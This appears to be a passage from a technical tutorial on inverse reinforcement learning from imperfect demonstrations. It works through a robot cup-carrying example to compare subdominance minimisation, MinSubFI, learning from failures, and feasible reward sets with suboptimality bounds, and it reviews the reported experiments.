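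Without the poor recording, the count on the fast side is two against one, and the minimum is still (4, 4). It also stays there if the poor operator takes 41 units of time instead of 21, or if the dataset contains a hundred copies of that recording. Deleting any one of the four recordings leaves the minimum unchanged, whereas under average suboptimality every such deletion moved it.

The poor operator was slow but not unusually smooth, so that recording is easy to beat on both features. A reckless operator's recording is harder to beat. Suppose someone slings the cup across the table at (2, 40). That is five times as jerky as necessary at that speed, but no behaviour can take 2 units of time or less and also be as smooth as the good operators, so the learner can't dominate this recording along with the others. The table shows the effect of adding reckless recordings to the original four.

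| Reckless recordings added | Minimising average suboptimality | Minimising subdominance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (6.5, 2.5) | (4, 4) |
| 1 | (2.4, 6.8) | (4, 4) |
| 3 | (1.1, 15.1) | (3.6, 4.5) |
| 10 | (0.6, 26.6) | (2.5, 6.3) |

With one reckless recording, the arm stays at (4, 4), because if it went any faster, two recordings would pull it towards speed and three towards smoothness. With two, the split is three against three, but the arm still stays because each further step towards speed would add slightly more jerkiness than it saves in time. With three, the arm moves to (3.6, 4.5), where it only just dominates the original four recordings. With ten, it is jerkier than any of the good operators.

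Subdominance therefore ignores only the demonstrations that the learner beats on every measure, not all bad ones. A recording that is terrible overall but extreme in one respect keeps pulling the learner in that direction. Its pull is limited, though, since a jerkiness of 4,000 would count the same as 40, and it takes a number of such recordings to do harm.

### The training loop

In practice Ziebart and colleagues fix β at 1 and learn the slopes along with the cost weights. They minimise the average subdominance plus a small penalty on large slopes, repeating four steps for each batch of demonstrations:

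1. Compute the behaviour that has the lowest cost under the current weights.
2. For each feature, find the support vectors, which are the demonstrations that the learner fails to beat by more than the margin.
3. For each support vector, update the slope: α_k ← α_k × exp(η × (f_k of the demonstration − f_k of the learner − λ × α_k)).
4. Raise the weight on that feature: w_k ← w_k × exp(η × α_k).

Here η is a step size and λ the strength of the penalty. The slope rises when the learner is ahead of a support vector and falls when it is behind. The weights in step 4 only ever go up, but what matters is their ratio. If time has more support vectors than jerkiness, and the slopes are equal, the weight on time grows faster and the next behaviour is quicker. (Step 4 is a shortcut that works even where costs change in jumps. An exact derivative is an alternative when the planning problem is smooth.)

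With learned slopes and a very light penalty, the cup example again ends at (4, 4). Both slopes settle at 2, so the margin is 0.5 and the subdominance is zero for all four recordings.

A feature can also drop out of training. If the learner does worse on it than the average demonstration, the slope that minimises the learner's subdominance on that feature is zero. Shah and colleagues warn about this and suggest starting from a policy that already does about as well as the average demonstration, or keeping the slopes above zero. On the cup data, the problem would affect any starting behaviour with a time above 9 or a jerkiness above 5.

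### How well the result carries over to new demonstrations

Only the support vectors influence the solution, and this gives a guarantee about demonstrations that the learner has not seen:

expected dominated share ≥ 1 − (number of support vectors ÷ number of demonstrations)

A leave-one-out test shows why. The learner trains on all but one demonstration, and the test checks whether it dominates the missing one. If the missing demonstration was not a support vector, removing it doesn't change the learner, which still beats it by the margin. If it was a support vector, the learner may fail to dominate it. The test's failure rate is therefore at most the share of demonstrations that are support vectors, and it estimates the failure rate on new demonstrations from the same population.

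With the learned margin of 0.5, the cup dataset has two support vectors, the slightly fast recording and the slightly smooth one, and the guarantee is 50%. With α fixed at 1, all four recordings lie on or inside the margin, so the guarantee drops to 0%, but the arm would still dominate whichever recording was left out. The bound is a worst case and is of little use on small datasets.

As Shah and colleagues spell out, it also requires the achievable combinations of features to form a convex set, one without dents, like the area on and above the cup's frontier. If the set isn't convex, removing a seemingly irrelevant recording might change the solution that training reaches.

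Ziebart and colleagues also prove that subdominance minimisation is Fisher consistent, meaning that with unlimited data it optimises the intended objective. If the learner could see the whole population of demonstrations, stretch or squeeze each feature's scale freely without reversing it, and count only the worst feature for each demonstration, minimising subdominance would give the highest dominated share that any behaviour can reach. Maximum margin planning lacks this property. Its costs can collapse to zero in a one-step choice where 40% of demonstrators pick one action and 30% pick each of two others.

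Real training cannot rescale features so freely, and this can change the result. Suppose the thousand operators who all aim for (4, 4) waste 4 units of time on average without becoming jerkier, and their delays follow an exponential distribution, so short delays are more common than long ones. The behaviour (4, 4) dominates all their recordings, but it only ties with them on jerkiness, which is not enough for a margin of 1. With both slopes fixed at 1, the arm slows to (5.3, 3) and dominates just 72% of the recordings. With a margin of 0.1, it returns to (4.1, 3.9) and dominates 97%. This is a good reason to learn the slopes and to check the dominated share at the end.

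### The cursor experiment

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method by having twenty people each move a computer cursor to 300 circular targets, all at least 200 pixels from the cursor's starting point. Some made one smooth movement, and others made a rough one followed by a correction. The six cost features were the summed squares of position, speed and acceleration, each measured along the line to the target and across it.

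The researchers trained on 200 of the targets and tested on the other 100. They used a relative form of subdominance, which compares features by ratio, so that long movements would not count more than short ones. They compared the result with the best trajectory under weights from MaxEnt IRL.

| Training data | Dominated share, subdominance | Dominated share, MaxEnt IRL |
|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations | 78% | 50% |
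| Slowest demonstrations removed, best result | | 72% |

The learner dominates the person in an extra 28% of the held-out recordings, meaning that no non-negative weights would make the person's movement better than the learner's.

MaxEnt IRL had lower suboptimality on the test data, as expected from its objective. It also put a large weight on acceleration along the line to the target. The subdominance learner put very little weight there, because a movement that dominates in speed usually dominates in acceleration too. Its weights mainly reflected the trade-off between getting close quickly and moving slowly. The subdominance learner's weights were also more stable. When it learned from a single target instead of all 200, the cost of the resulting behaviour was on average 1.03% higher under the cost function learned from all 200, compared with 3.68% higher for MaxEnt IRL.

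The researchers narrowed the gap between MaxEnt IRL and the subdominance learner by removing a growing percentage of the slowest training recordings for each target. MaxEnt IRL improved most when the first few were removed, which fits its sensitivity to outliers. The subdominance learner got slowly worse, since cleaning removed support vectors that resembled the test data. Once 70% or more of the recordings were gone, leaving at most six of the twenty people's attempts at each target, MaxEnt IRL did better than subdominance on the uncleaned test set. When the researchers cleaned the test set in the same way, subdominance led at every level. MaxEnt IRL never reached the 78% that subdominance achieved without any cleaning.

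So heavy filtering and subdominance do not combine well, and the older method may work better for someone who has already thrown out most of a dataset. Ziebart and colleagues also acknowledge that completion time is a good signal of quality for pointing at targets. Other tasks may not have such a convenient signal.

The experiment did not test the method on new people. The split was by target, so the same twenty people supplied both the training and the test recordings.

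### Training a policy on subdominance

The 2022 method has to solve a planning problem at every update, and it can only produce behaviours that are optimal for some weighted sum of the features. Shah and colleagues removed both restrictions in 2025. Their method, MinSubFI, runs the current policy, compares the features of the run with those of the demonstrations, and uses the negative subdominance as the reward for an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, without learning a cost function.

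They justify this with the satisficing theory mentioned at the start, in which a demonstration is acceptable to the person who gave it if its cost is below some private threshold. A run that dominates the demonstration is also below that threshold, so there is no need to learn the threshold or the weights.

They also work with snippets, which are short stretches of a recording. When whole recordings are compared, the learner beats the poor cup recording so easily that it learns nothing from it, even if the recording's only fault is a pause at the start. The snippet version starts the learner from a state in the recording, compares stretches of similar length, and trains on the pair where the learner falls furthest short. The good part of the poor recording could then become a support vector.

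The table shows the average true return, which the learners had no access to, for five versions of MinSubFI. "Offline" trains only on the recordings. "Learned features" replaces the supplied cost features with three that a network learns from recordings labelled acceptable or unacceptable. The demonstrations came from half-competent programs, except in the last row, where they came from human players.

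| Task | Demonstrations | Best competing method | Whole runs | Fixed snippets | Chosen snippets | Offline | Learned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 116 | 200 (adversarial imitation) | 198 | 199 | 197 | 200 | 200 |
| Moon lander | 113 | 256 (adversarial imitation) | 268 | 268 | 266 | 268 | −269 |
| Hopper | 858 | 2,657 (T-REX) | 1,470 | 1,070 | 849 | 570 | 1,373 |
| Half-cheetah | 686 | 1,595 (adversarial imitation) | 1,591 | 1,591 | 1,576 | 1,626 | 1,463 |
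| Walker | 891 | 526 (cloning) | 1,688 | 1,861 | 1,446 | 1,461 | 2,592 |
| Moon lander, human players | 173 | −75 (cloning) | 193 | 6 | −76 | −25 | −487 |

On the programs' demonstrations, the version that compares whole runs beat the demonstrators' average everywhere. It was the most dependable of the five.

The human data were much harder. The whole-run version scored 193, a little above the players' average of 173 and far below their best landing of 303. The other four versions fell far short of the average, including both snippet versions, even though snippets ought to help with human recordings that mix good and bad stretches. All the competing methods did badly too, and the best of them, cloning, scored −75. Each figure averages three training runs, and Shah and colleagues did not tune any of the methods extensively. The whole-run result is encouraging, but one success among five versions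 on the only human dataset doesn't establish that the approach copes with human unevenness in general.

On the hopper, a version of T-REX that learned a weighted sum of the same cost features scored 2,657, against 1,470 for the best MinSubFI version. T-REX had extra information because its recordings were sorted into four quality levels. These results give no reason to forgo such a ranking when one is available. Shah and colleagues also retrained the methods after removing the best 10% to 40% of the recordings. MinSubFI generally held up better than T-REX as quality fell, but T-REX did exceptionally well on the half-cheetah.

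Adding up costs over time causes another failure. An attempt that ends early accumulates less cost, so a learner can reduce its subdominance by failing fast. Suppose that every step costs 10 and reaching the goal costs nothing. A demonstration that succeeds after four steps costs 40, a slower success costs 60, and a crash on the third step costs 30, so the crash dominates the demonstration. Similarly, an arm that dropped the cup at once would beat every operator on both time and jerkiness.

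The remedy is to pad short attempts with a fixed penalty for each missing step, up to a length sufficient to finish the task. Shah and colleagues used padding when the cost features were misaligned with the goal and training began from a random policy. An engineer could also require success, as in the cup example, which counts only behaviours that get the cup across.

### The features have to be right

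Any method with a weighted cost needs features, but this one depends on them more. If a relevant feature is missing, the learner can beat a demonstration on every listed feature and still be worse. For example, if the poor cup operator was slow because a laptop was in the way, (4, 4) still easily beats that recording on time and jerkiness, so the learner ignores the recording, much as a filter on duration would delete it. If distance from the laptop is added as a feature, the recording becomes a support vector on that feature.

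Memarrast and colleagues acknowledge this in their application, which trains classifiers to beat human-like decisions on accuracy and several measures of fairness. They write that the method can't detect a kind of unfairness that nobody chose to measure, and that it assumes the decisions were well-intentioned. A classifier could beat biased decision-makers on every measure and still not be fair enough.

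Learning the features is a partial solution. On the walker, the version of MinSubFI with learned features had the highest return of all, 2,592, but on both lander datasets it was the worst of the five versions, so it cannot yet replace a person who knows the task. A simpler precaution is to watch the recordings that the learner beats by the widest margins. Each is either a poor demonstration or a sign that the feature list is missing something.

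If we don't know whether a feature should be high or low, we can still use Syed and Schapire's trick of including it twice with opposite signs. Without a margin, the two subdominances add up to the distance between the learner and the demonstration on that feature. Minimising the sum of these distances over all demonstrations moves the learner towards their median. One very slow recording hardly affects the median, so this fallback handles the cup data better than matching the mean would. However, the learner no longer tries to beat the demonstrations on that feature.

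### Dominance gets rarer as features multiply

If a learner beats 90% of demonstrations on each feature, and its results on different features are independent, it dominates 81% of demonstrations when there are two features, 53% when there are six, and only 2% when there are 36. Shah and colleagues reached 36 in their experiments by multiplying each pair of the lander's six cost features together, though only 21 of those products are distinct.

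Real features overlap, so the decline is usually less steep than this. In the cursor experiment the learner reached 78% with six features, partly because a learner that beat people on speed tended to beat them on acceleration too. Memarrast and colleagues used four conflicting measures, prediction error and three kinds of difference between groups. Their classifier beat between 96% and 100% of the reference decisions on all four at once. But existing algorithms had generated those decisions, some of them from deliberately corrupted data, so the test shows what is possible against noisy programs but is little evidence of what is possible against people.

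Subdominance also remains useful where full dominance is impossible, because it still measures how far short the learner falls on each feature. The newest evidence comes from Kitaoka (2026), in *Outperformance Inverse Optimization*, who pursues the same aim in planning problems with whole-number choices, such as how many of each item to pack. In terms of cost, his loss for one observed decision is

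loss = lowest cost of any option that dominates the decision − lowest cost of any option

The loss is zero when some best option under the weights dominates what the person did. On the cup data, every weight on time between 0.44 and 0.56 gives zero loss for all four recordings. Because the loss has no margin, it does not favour (4, 4) over the other behaviours that dominate the recordings.

Kitaoka compared this loss with ordinary suboptimality on five kinds of problem, using three optimisation algorithms for each. His loss did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons. In a packing problem with 100 features, one of the algorithms found weights that beat all 20 observed decisions in 76% of trials with his loss, and in none with suboptimality. Such weights were certain to exist, because he had made the observed decisions by worsening optimal ones. On data about which papers researchers cite, a better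 result meant only a smaller total shortfall. He also proves that when the learned weights do beat every observed decision, the bound on failures in new cases is roughly proportional to the number of features divided by the number of observations, so using more features calls for more observations.

Kitaoka also gives an example that no choice of weights can solve. Three options score (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), where higher is better. Neither of the others dominates (1, 1), but under any weights that add up to 1, it scores 1 and one of the others scores at least 1.5. A learner that acts by optimising a weighted sum will therefore never choose (1, 1), even if every demonstrator did. MinSubFI avoids this problem because it trains the policy directly.

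### Does a high dominated share mean good behaviour?

The main result of the 2022 work, 78% against 50%, uses a measure that subdominance was designed to improve and MaxEnt IRL was not. The comparison did use held-out targets, and a high dominated share is valuable in itself when the true weights are unknown. But the result would be more convincing if the advantage also appeared on a measure that neither method trains on.

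In the 2025 experiments, the share of demonstrations a policy dominated was only loosely linked to its true return. Shah and colleagues divide the dominated share by the rate at which one random demonstration dominates another. On the cup data that rate is 2 in 12, so (4, 4) would score 6 and (6.47, 2.47) would score 1.5. Competing methods had the highest ratio in three of the five tasks with demonstrations from programs. Cloning scored 8.73 on the walker and adversarial imitation scored 6.40 on the hopper, the two highest ratios in the comparison, yet both policies earned lower true returns than the average demonstration. On the moon lander, the MinSubFI version with learned features had the best ratio, 2.24, and a return of −269. Policies that end their attempts early may explain some of this, since a short run has low total costs.

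The ratios do support a narrower claim. The whole-run version of MinSubFI scored above 1 on all five tasks, while the competing methods often scored zero because they drove one or two features very low and let another grow. T-REX, for example, kept the pole upright almost perfectly but moved the cart far more than the demonstrators had.

Engineers who use this approach should therefore report the dominated share alongside a measure that is not among the cost features, such as whether the cup arrived and how much was left in it.

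## Learning from poor demonstrations whose quality is known

Filtering and subdominance both remove the poor cup recording's influence, but someone who knows roughly how poor it is can learn from it. If the time the operator wasted lowered the reward by at most a known amount, that limits how heavily the reward can penalize time.

### Learning from failures

The crudest knowledge of quality is a label saying that an attempt failed. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, observe that such attempts are often easy to get, since a non-expert with a safe simulator can show many ways of going wrong. Their method, IRLF, is a form of MaxEnt IRL with two sets of reward weights, one from the successes and one from the failures. The reward uses their sum. (These are reward weights, so a higher weight makes the learner seek more of the feature.)

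success weight on feature k ← success weight − a × (learner's f_k − successes' average f_k)

failure weight on feature k = (learner's f_k − failures' average f_k) ÷ λ

The first line is ordinary feature matching with step size a. The second pushes the learner away from the failures. If the learner already collides less often than the failed attempts did, the failure weight on collisions is negative, which makes the learner collide even less. Training starts with a large λ, so the failures have little effect at first, and lowers it gradually. Without this schedule, the weights tended to swing back and forth.

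A failed attempt may be wrong in only one respect. Where the failures resemble the successes on some feature, a learner that matches the successes is also close to the failures, so the failure weight on that feature stays small. In one simulated test, a robot had to reach a target while avoiding a moving obstacle, and the failed attempts reached the target but hit the obstacle. IRLF still learned to aim for the target, and did better than MaxEnt IRL trained only on the successes.

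Shiarlis and colleagues also used recordings from a telepresence robot that approached people. An expert gave 47 demonstrations. The 59 failures came from a simulator for safety, and in them someone deliberately ran into people, followed them or stood too close. IRLF again did better. But because the true reward was unknown, the researchers learned one reward from each set of recordings, treated these two rewards as the true ones and generated new demonstrations from them. The test therefore shows less about real people than the use of recordings suggests. LEOPARD, from 2025, can also use failures.

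Labelling the poor cup recording a failure would not help much. IRLF requires the learner's average features to equal those of the successes, here (5, 5). Because all four recordings start from the same state, this requirement already fixes the learner's distance from the failure, and training cannot increase it. Training therefore converges to the same weights as it would without the poor recording. Failures can change the final weights when they start from different states than the successes. They may also speed up training, which could explain part of the gain in the simulated robot tests, where successes and failures shared their starting states and the comparison came after 60 rounds.

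The label is also wrong, since the poor operator did get the cup across. A numerical score for how bad the attempt was would describe it better.

### The feasible reward set

Most methods so far pick one reward function. An alternative is to keep the feasible reward set, which is every reward function that fits what we know. With a single optimal expert, this set contains all the reward functions under which no policy does better than the expert's, and it is usually large.

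Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens when less skilled demonstrators join the optimal one. Their example is a racing team that has recordings of professionals, test drivers and young talents. For each weaker demonstrator i, the team knows a bound ξ_i on the loss:

expert's expected total reward − demonstrator i's expected total reward ≤ ξ_i, from every starting state

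A reward stays in the set only if it makes the expert optimal and respects all the bounds.

Suppose two actions have rewards r₁ and r₂, each between 0 and 1. If the expert picks the first action, we learn that r₁ ≥ r₂, which leaves half of the possible pairs. If another demonstrator picks the second action, and we know that this choice gives up at most 0.5 in reward, we also learn that r₁ − r₂ ≤ 0.5. This removes a quarter of the remaining pairs, because the weaker demonstration limits how much better the first action can be.

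A weaker demonstrator who always acts like the expert adds nothing, and neither does one with a very loose bound. The most informative are those who behave very differently from the expert and still do nearly as well. Poiani and colleagues make this precise for any action that the expert never takes:

loss from taking the action once ≤ ξ_i ÷ (how often demonstrator i takes it)

The frequency is the expected count per run, with later steps given less weight. If an operator pauses about four times and loses at most 2 in total, each pause accounts for a loss of at most 0.5.

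An earlier version of the paper, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024), proves that estimating the smaller set never takes less data than estimating the set from the expert alone, and can take much more when the weaker demonstrators rarely take some actions. The researchers left practical algorithms to future work.

### Dropping the optimal expert

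A dataset like the cup's has no optimal expert. Kim and colleagues define the set without one. Each demonstrator k comes with a bound ε_k, and a reward r is feasible if

best achievable return under r − demonstrator k's return under r ≤ ε_k, for every k

Here the return is an average reward per step, with later steps counting less. It equals the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the pair's reward times d_k, the share of time the demonstrator spends on that pair. The rewards are non-negative and add up to 1 across all pairs, because a bound is meaningful only if the rewards have a fixed scale.

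The best achievable return looks awkward, since it depends on r. The researchers replace it with a value v(s) for each state and require

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ × expected v of the next state, for every state and action

(1 − γ) × average v of the starting states − demonstrator k's return ≤ ε_k, for every k

The first condition ensures that v never underestimates what a policy could earn. The second adds one linear constraint for each demonstrator. A standard linear programming solver can handle both, at least when there are few enough states to list.

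The feasible set contains the reward functions that every demonstrator allows, so adding a demonstrator can only shrink it or leave it unchanged. A hundred copies of one recording with the same bound therefore have no more influence than a single copy, whereas in MaxEnt IRL the extra copies would give that recording more weight.

For the cup, we can describe the set by the weight on time, w, with 1 − w on jerkiness. Suppose that the true weights are equal, so that the suboptimalities are 1 and 9 as before, and that someone gives slightly generous bounds of 1.1 and 9.5. The slightly fast recording then requires

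4.5w + 5.5 × (1 − w) − 8 × √(w × (1 − w)) ≤ 1.1

which rules out any weight on time below about 0.43. The slightly smooth recording rules out anything above 0.57, and the balanced one adds no further limit.

| What we know about suboptimality | Possible weight on time | Time taken by the best behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Good: at most 1.1 each | 0.43 to 0.57 | 3.5 to 4.6 |
| Good: at most 1.1. Poor: at most 9.5 | 0.43 to 0.53 | 3.8 to 4.6 |
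| Good: at most 1.1. Poor: 8.5 to 9.5 | 0.47 to 0.53 | 3.8 to 4.3 |
| Poor alone: at most 9.5 | 0 to 0.53 | 3.8 or more |
| Poor alone: 8.5 to 9.5 | 0.47 to 0.53 | 3.8 to 4.3 |
| All four: at most 1.1 | None | None |

The bound on the poor recording removes the weights from 0.53 to 0.57, because under those weights the wasted time would make the recording's suboptimality greater than 9.5. Kim and colleagues prove that a new demonstrator shrinks the set of remaining rewards exactly when the bound on its suboptimality is below the largest value those rewards allow. For the poor recording, that value is about 10.1, at a weight of 0.57, so a looser bound would have removed fewer weights, and a bound of 11 would have removed none.

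A perfect demonstration also satisfies the upper bound of 9.5, so the poor recording alone still allows a weight of nearly 0 on time and an arm that crawls. Knowing that the recording is at least 8.5 worse than optimal rules that out. With both limits, this one recording constrains the weights more tightly than the three good ones do with their bounds of 1.1. Poiani and colleagues show that their theory extends to lower bounds, and *Reward Compatibility* (2025) defines a feasible set with a lower and an upper limit on the expert's suboptimality.

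*Reward Compatibility* also criticizes such sets for treating rewards that barely violate a bound the same as those that violate it by a lot. The upper bound of 9.5 on the poor recording's suboptimality excludes both a weight of 0.54, which gives 9.65, and a weight of 0.9, which gives 17, although a small error in the bound could explain the first violation. The paper therefore replaces set membership with a score for how compatible each reward is with the demonstrations.

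### Can poor demonstrations alone reveal the reward?

To judge how close the feasible set comes to the right rewards, Kim and colleagues take the truly optimal behaviour d\* and ask how bad it could look:

gap = the largest suboptimality of d\* under any reward in the set

If the gap is zero, the truly optimal behaviour is optimal under every remaining reward. Both guarantees assume that the bounds are correct and so never exclude a true reward.

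One guarantee covers demonstrators who are, between them, nearly optimal:

gap ≤ smallest value, over all mixtures of the demonstrators, of ‖d_mix − d\*‖₁ + ε_mix

Here d_mix is a weighted average of the demonstrators' behaviour, and ε_mix is the average of their bounds with the same weights. The first term sums the absolute differences between the mixture and the optimal behaviour over all state-action pairs. If some mixture spends 10% of its time differently from the optimum, that term is 0.2, and if ε_mix is 0.1, the gap is at most 0.3.

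The other guarantee does not need anyone to be nearly optimal. Call a reward r̃ wrong if d\* loses more than δ under it. The theorem says that the gap is at most δ if, for every wrong reward, there is a demonstrator k and some reward r′ that makes d\* optimal, such that

(r̃ − r′) · (d\* − d_k) > 0

and demonstrator k's suboptimality under r′ lies between ε_k − δ and ε_k

The first line says that moving from r′ to r̃ increases the lead of d\* over the demonstrator. The second says that the demonstrator was already close to their limit. Adding up the pieces shows why r̃ cannot survive:

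demonstrator k's suboptimality under r̃ = (suboptimality of d\* under r̃) + (increase in the lead) + (k's suboptimality under r′) > δ + 0 + (ε_k − δ) = ε_k

So r̃ violates demonstrator k's bound. The demonstrators can all be bad, as long as they are bad in enough different ways and the bounds are nearly exact.

The poor cup operator's recording can rule out only weights on time that are too high, because raising that weight makes wasted time look worse. A lower limit has to come from something else. Suppose a second poor operator is as jerky as the first is slow, at (5, 21), also with a bound of 9.5. That recording rules out any weight on time below 0.47. Together, the two poor recordings narrow the weight to between 0.47 and 0.53 without any good demonstration. Under every weight in that range, the cost of (4, 4) is at most 0.01 above that of the best behaviour.

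### Where MaxEnt and rankings go wrong

Kim and colleagues also prove that on datasets where their own bound on the gap is arbitrarily small, MaxEnt IRL and ranking methods can still have a large error.

Their example for MaxEnt has two actions. One demonstrator picks the better action nearly always and has a tight bound. Many others always pick the worse action, and their bound is too loose to rule out any reward, so the feasible set depends only on the good demonstrator, however many bad ones there are. MaxEnt IRL gives each bad demonstrator less weight, but enough of them together still outweigh the good one. If the good demonstrator is right 90% of the time and has a precision of 5, against 1 for each of the others, eleven bad demonstrators are enough to make the worse action look better by half the reward scale. The feasible set allows an error of at most 0.11. Estimating the precisions,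 as IRLEED does, would not help here, because people who always make the same mistake look skilled.

The example for rankings is less convincing. A good demonstrator always picks the best of three actions, two mediocre ones mostly pick the second, and a bad one picks the third. The ranking places the good demonstrator and both mediocre ones above the bad one. Two of these three comparisons favour the second action, so T-REX's loss puts all the reward there. But the ranking omits the most useful comparison, between the good demonstrator and the mediocre ones, while the feasible-set method is given the information that the good demonstrator is perfect. The example shows that rankings can fail but gives little evidence of how often they would.

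### Choosing one reward from the set

A robot needs a single reward to act on, and the feasible set may still contain useless ones. If every state-action pair can have its own reward, making them all equal satisfies every bound, because then nobody is suboptimal. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the reward that does most to separate the demonstrators from a policy known to be bad:

maximise (average return of the demonstrators − return of the bad policy), within the feasible set

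This brings back the average that caused the trouble in MaxEnt IRL, although the bounds now limit its effect. On the cup data the objective is linear in w, so the answer is always at one end of the range. With a bad policy at (30, 30), the answer is the smallest weight on time, 0.43, and the arm moves at about (4.6, 3.5), slightly slower than the fastest good operator. With a bad policy at (40, 20), it is the largest weight, 0.53, and the arm takes 3.8 units of time. The choice of bad policy therefore determines the weight, which nobody intended. Taking the middle of the range instead gives about (4.1, 3.9), which dominates all four recordings.

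An engineer can also narrow the set by requiring undemonstrated behaviour to be worse by some margin, or by adding comparisons such as "this operator beats that one by at least 2", which are linear constraints too. For problems too large for a linear program, the researchers train neural networks for r and v and add a penalty whenever a constraint fails.

### Shortcuts and arithmetic tools

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that each carry the traveller from one square to another. In one test, each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal and otherwise took the best route that ignored portals. In the other, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two and so on, up to a perfect demonstrator who knew all 20. The table shows how suboptimal the truly best behaviour looked under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps, so lower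 is better.

| Demonstrators | Number | Feasible set | MaxEnt IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one portal | 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| | 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |
| Each knows one more than the last | 1 | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| | 20 | 0.002 | 0.330 |

The first test fits the second guarantee well. The individual demonstrators did not improve, but together they covered all the portals, and the error fell by almost 90%. MaxEnt IRL hardly improved, because each portal was ignored by 19 of the 20 demonstrators. Its error stayed at 0.330 even when the data included a perfect demonstrator.

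The other experiment used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The task was to answer arithmetic questions by writing a chain of one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. After training, the model had to score the correct chain above one with a single wrong tool name. Averaged over one to five demonstrators, it did so 70.2% of the time with the feasible-set method and 32.3% with MaxEnt IRL. The feasible-set method's rate rose from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with five.

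A score of 32.3% is worse than guessing, so MaxEnt IRL had learned something misleading from the faulty chains. But the comparison was not quite even, because the feasible-set method also received an example of bad behaviour. In that example, every tool name was "unknown", the same word that the demonstrators wrote when they were wrong, which gave the method a good deal of information about which parts of the demonstrations were unreliable. The experiment also did not test whether a model trained on the learned reward would write better chains.

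All the demonstrators were programs that knew certain things perfectly and others not at all, which is seldom true of real operators. In both experiments, every demonstrator also had the same bound of 0.1, even the perfect one in the grid. The results therefore support combining constraints, but they don't show what happens when people supply different bounds and get some of them wrong.

### Where the bounds come from

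It is hard to say how suboptimal a demonstration is without knowing the reward, which is what we want to find. Poiani and colleagues suggest some cases where a bound follows from other knowledge. Suppose that a demonstrator wants the same thing as the expert but is more short-sighted, with a discount factor of γ′ instead of γ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss is at most

2 × |γ − γ′| ÷ ((1 − γ) × (1 − γ′))

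When γ is 0.95, the total reward can't exceed 20. A demonstrator with γ′ at 0.94 loses at most 6.7, which is a useful bound, but at 0.9 the formula gives a bound of 20, which doesn't rule out any possible loss.

They also give a bound of ε ÷ (1 − γ) for a demonstrator whose action probabilities differ from the expert's by at most ε in any state. This looks too small. Suppose an operator copies the expert but has a 5% chance at each step of dropping the cup for good, so that ε is 0.1, and each step with the cup in hand earns 1. The formula gives a maximum loss of 2, but the expert earns 20 and the operator about 10. Dividing by 1 − γ a second time gives a safe bound, but here it is 40, which is useless because the expert earns only 20.

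Where no such argument applies, Kim and colleagues suggest treating the bounds as settings to tune. An engineer starts with loose bounds and tightens them gradually, while watching how well the result performs and how badly it violates the constraints. On the cup data, this goes wrong if all four recordings share one bound. The poor recording has a suboptimality of at least 4.06 under any weights, and it reaches that minimum when time has only 5% of the weight. Tightening the shared bound as far as possible therefore gives time 5% of the weight and produces an arm that takes 17 units of time, which is much worse than MaxEnt IRL on the same data. The poor recording alone determines this result, so demonstrators of different quality need different bounds.

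A bound that is far too tight can rule out all weights, which shows that something is wrong. This happens if someone mistakes the poor recording for a good one and bounds it at 1.1. Removing one bound at a time then locates the conflict, since some weights remain only when the poor recording's bound is removed. The cause may be a wrong bound or a missing feature, such as the laptop in the cup's path. This warning depends on having a short list of features that each carry a penalty. When each state-action pair can have its own reward, equal rewards always satisfy the bounds, so the set of possible rewards is never empty.

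Smaller mistakes go unnoticed. If the poor recording's true suboptimality is 9 but the bound is set to 8.5, the remaining weights run from 0.43 to 0.47. This range looks reasonable, but it excludes the true weight of 0.5. It is better to set the bound too high, because that only leaves more rewards to choose from.
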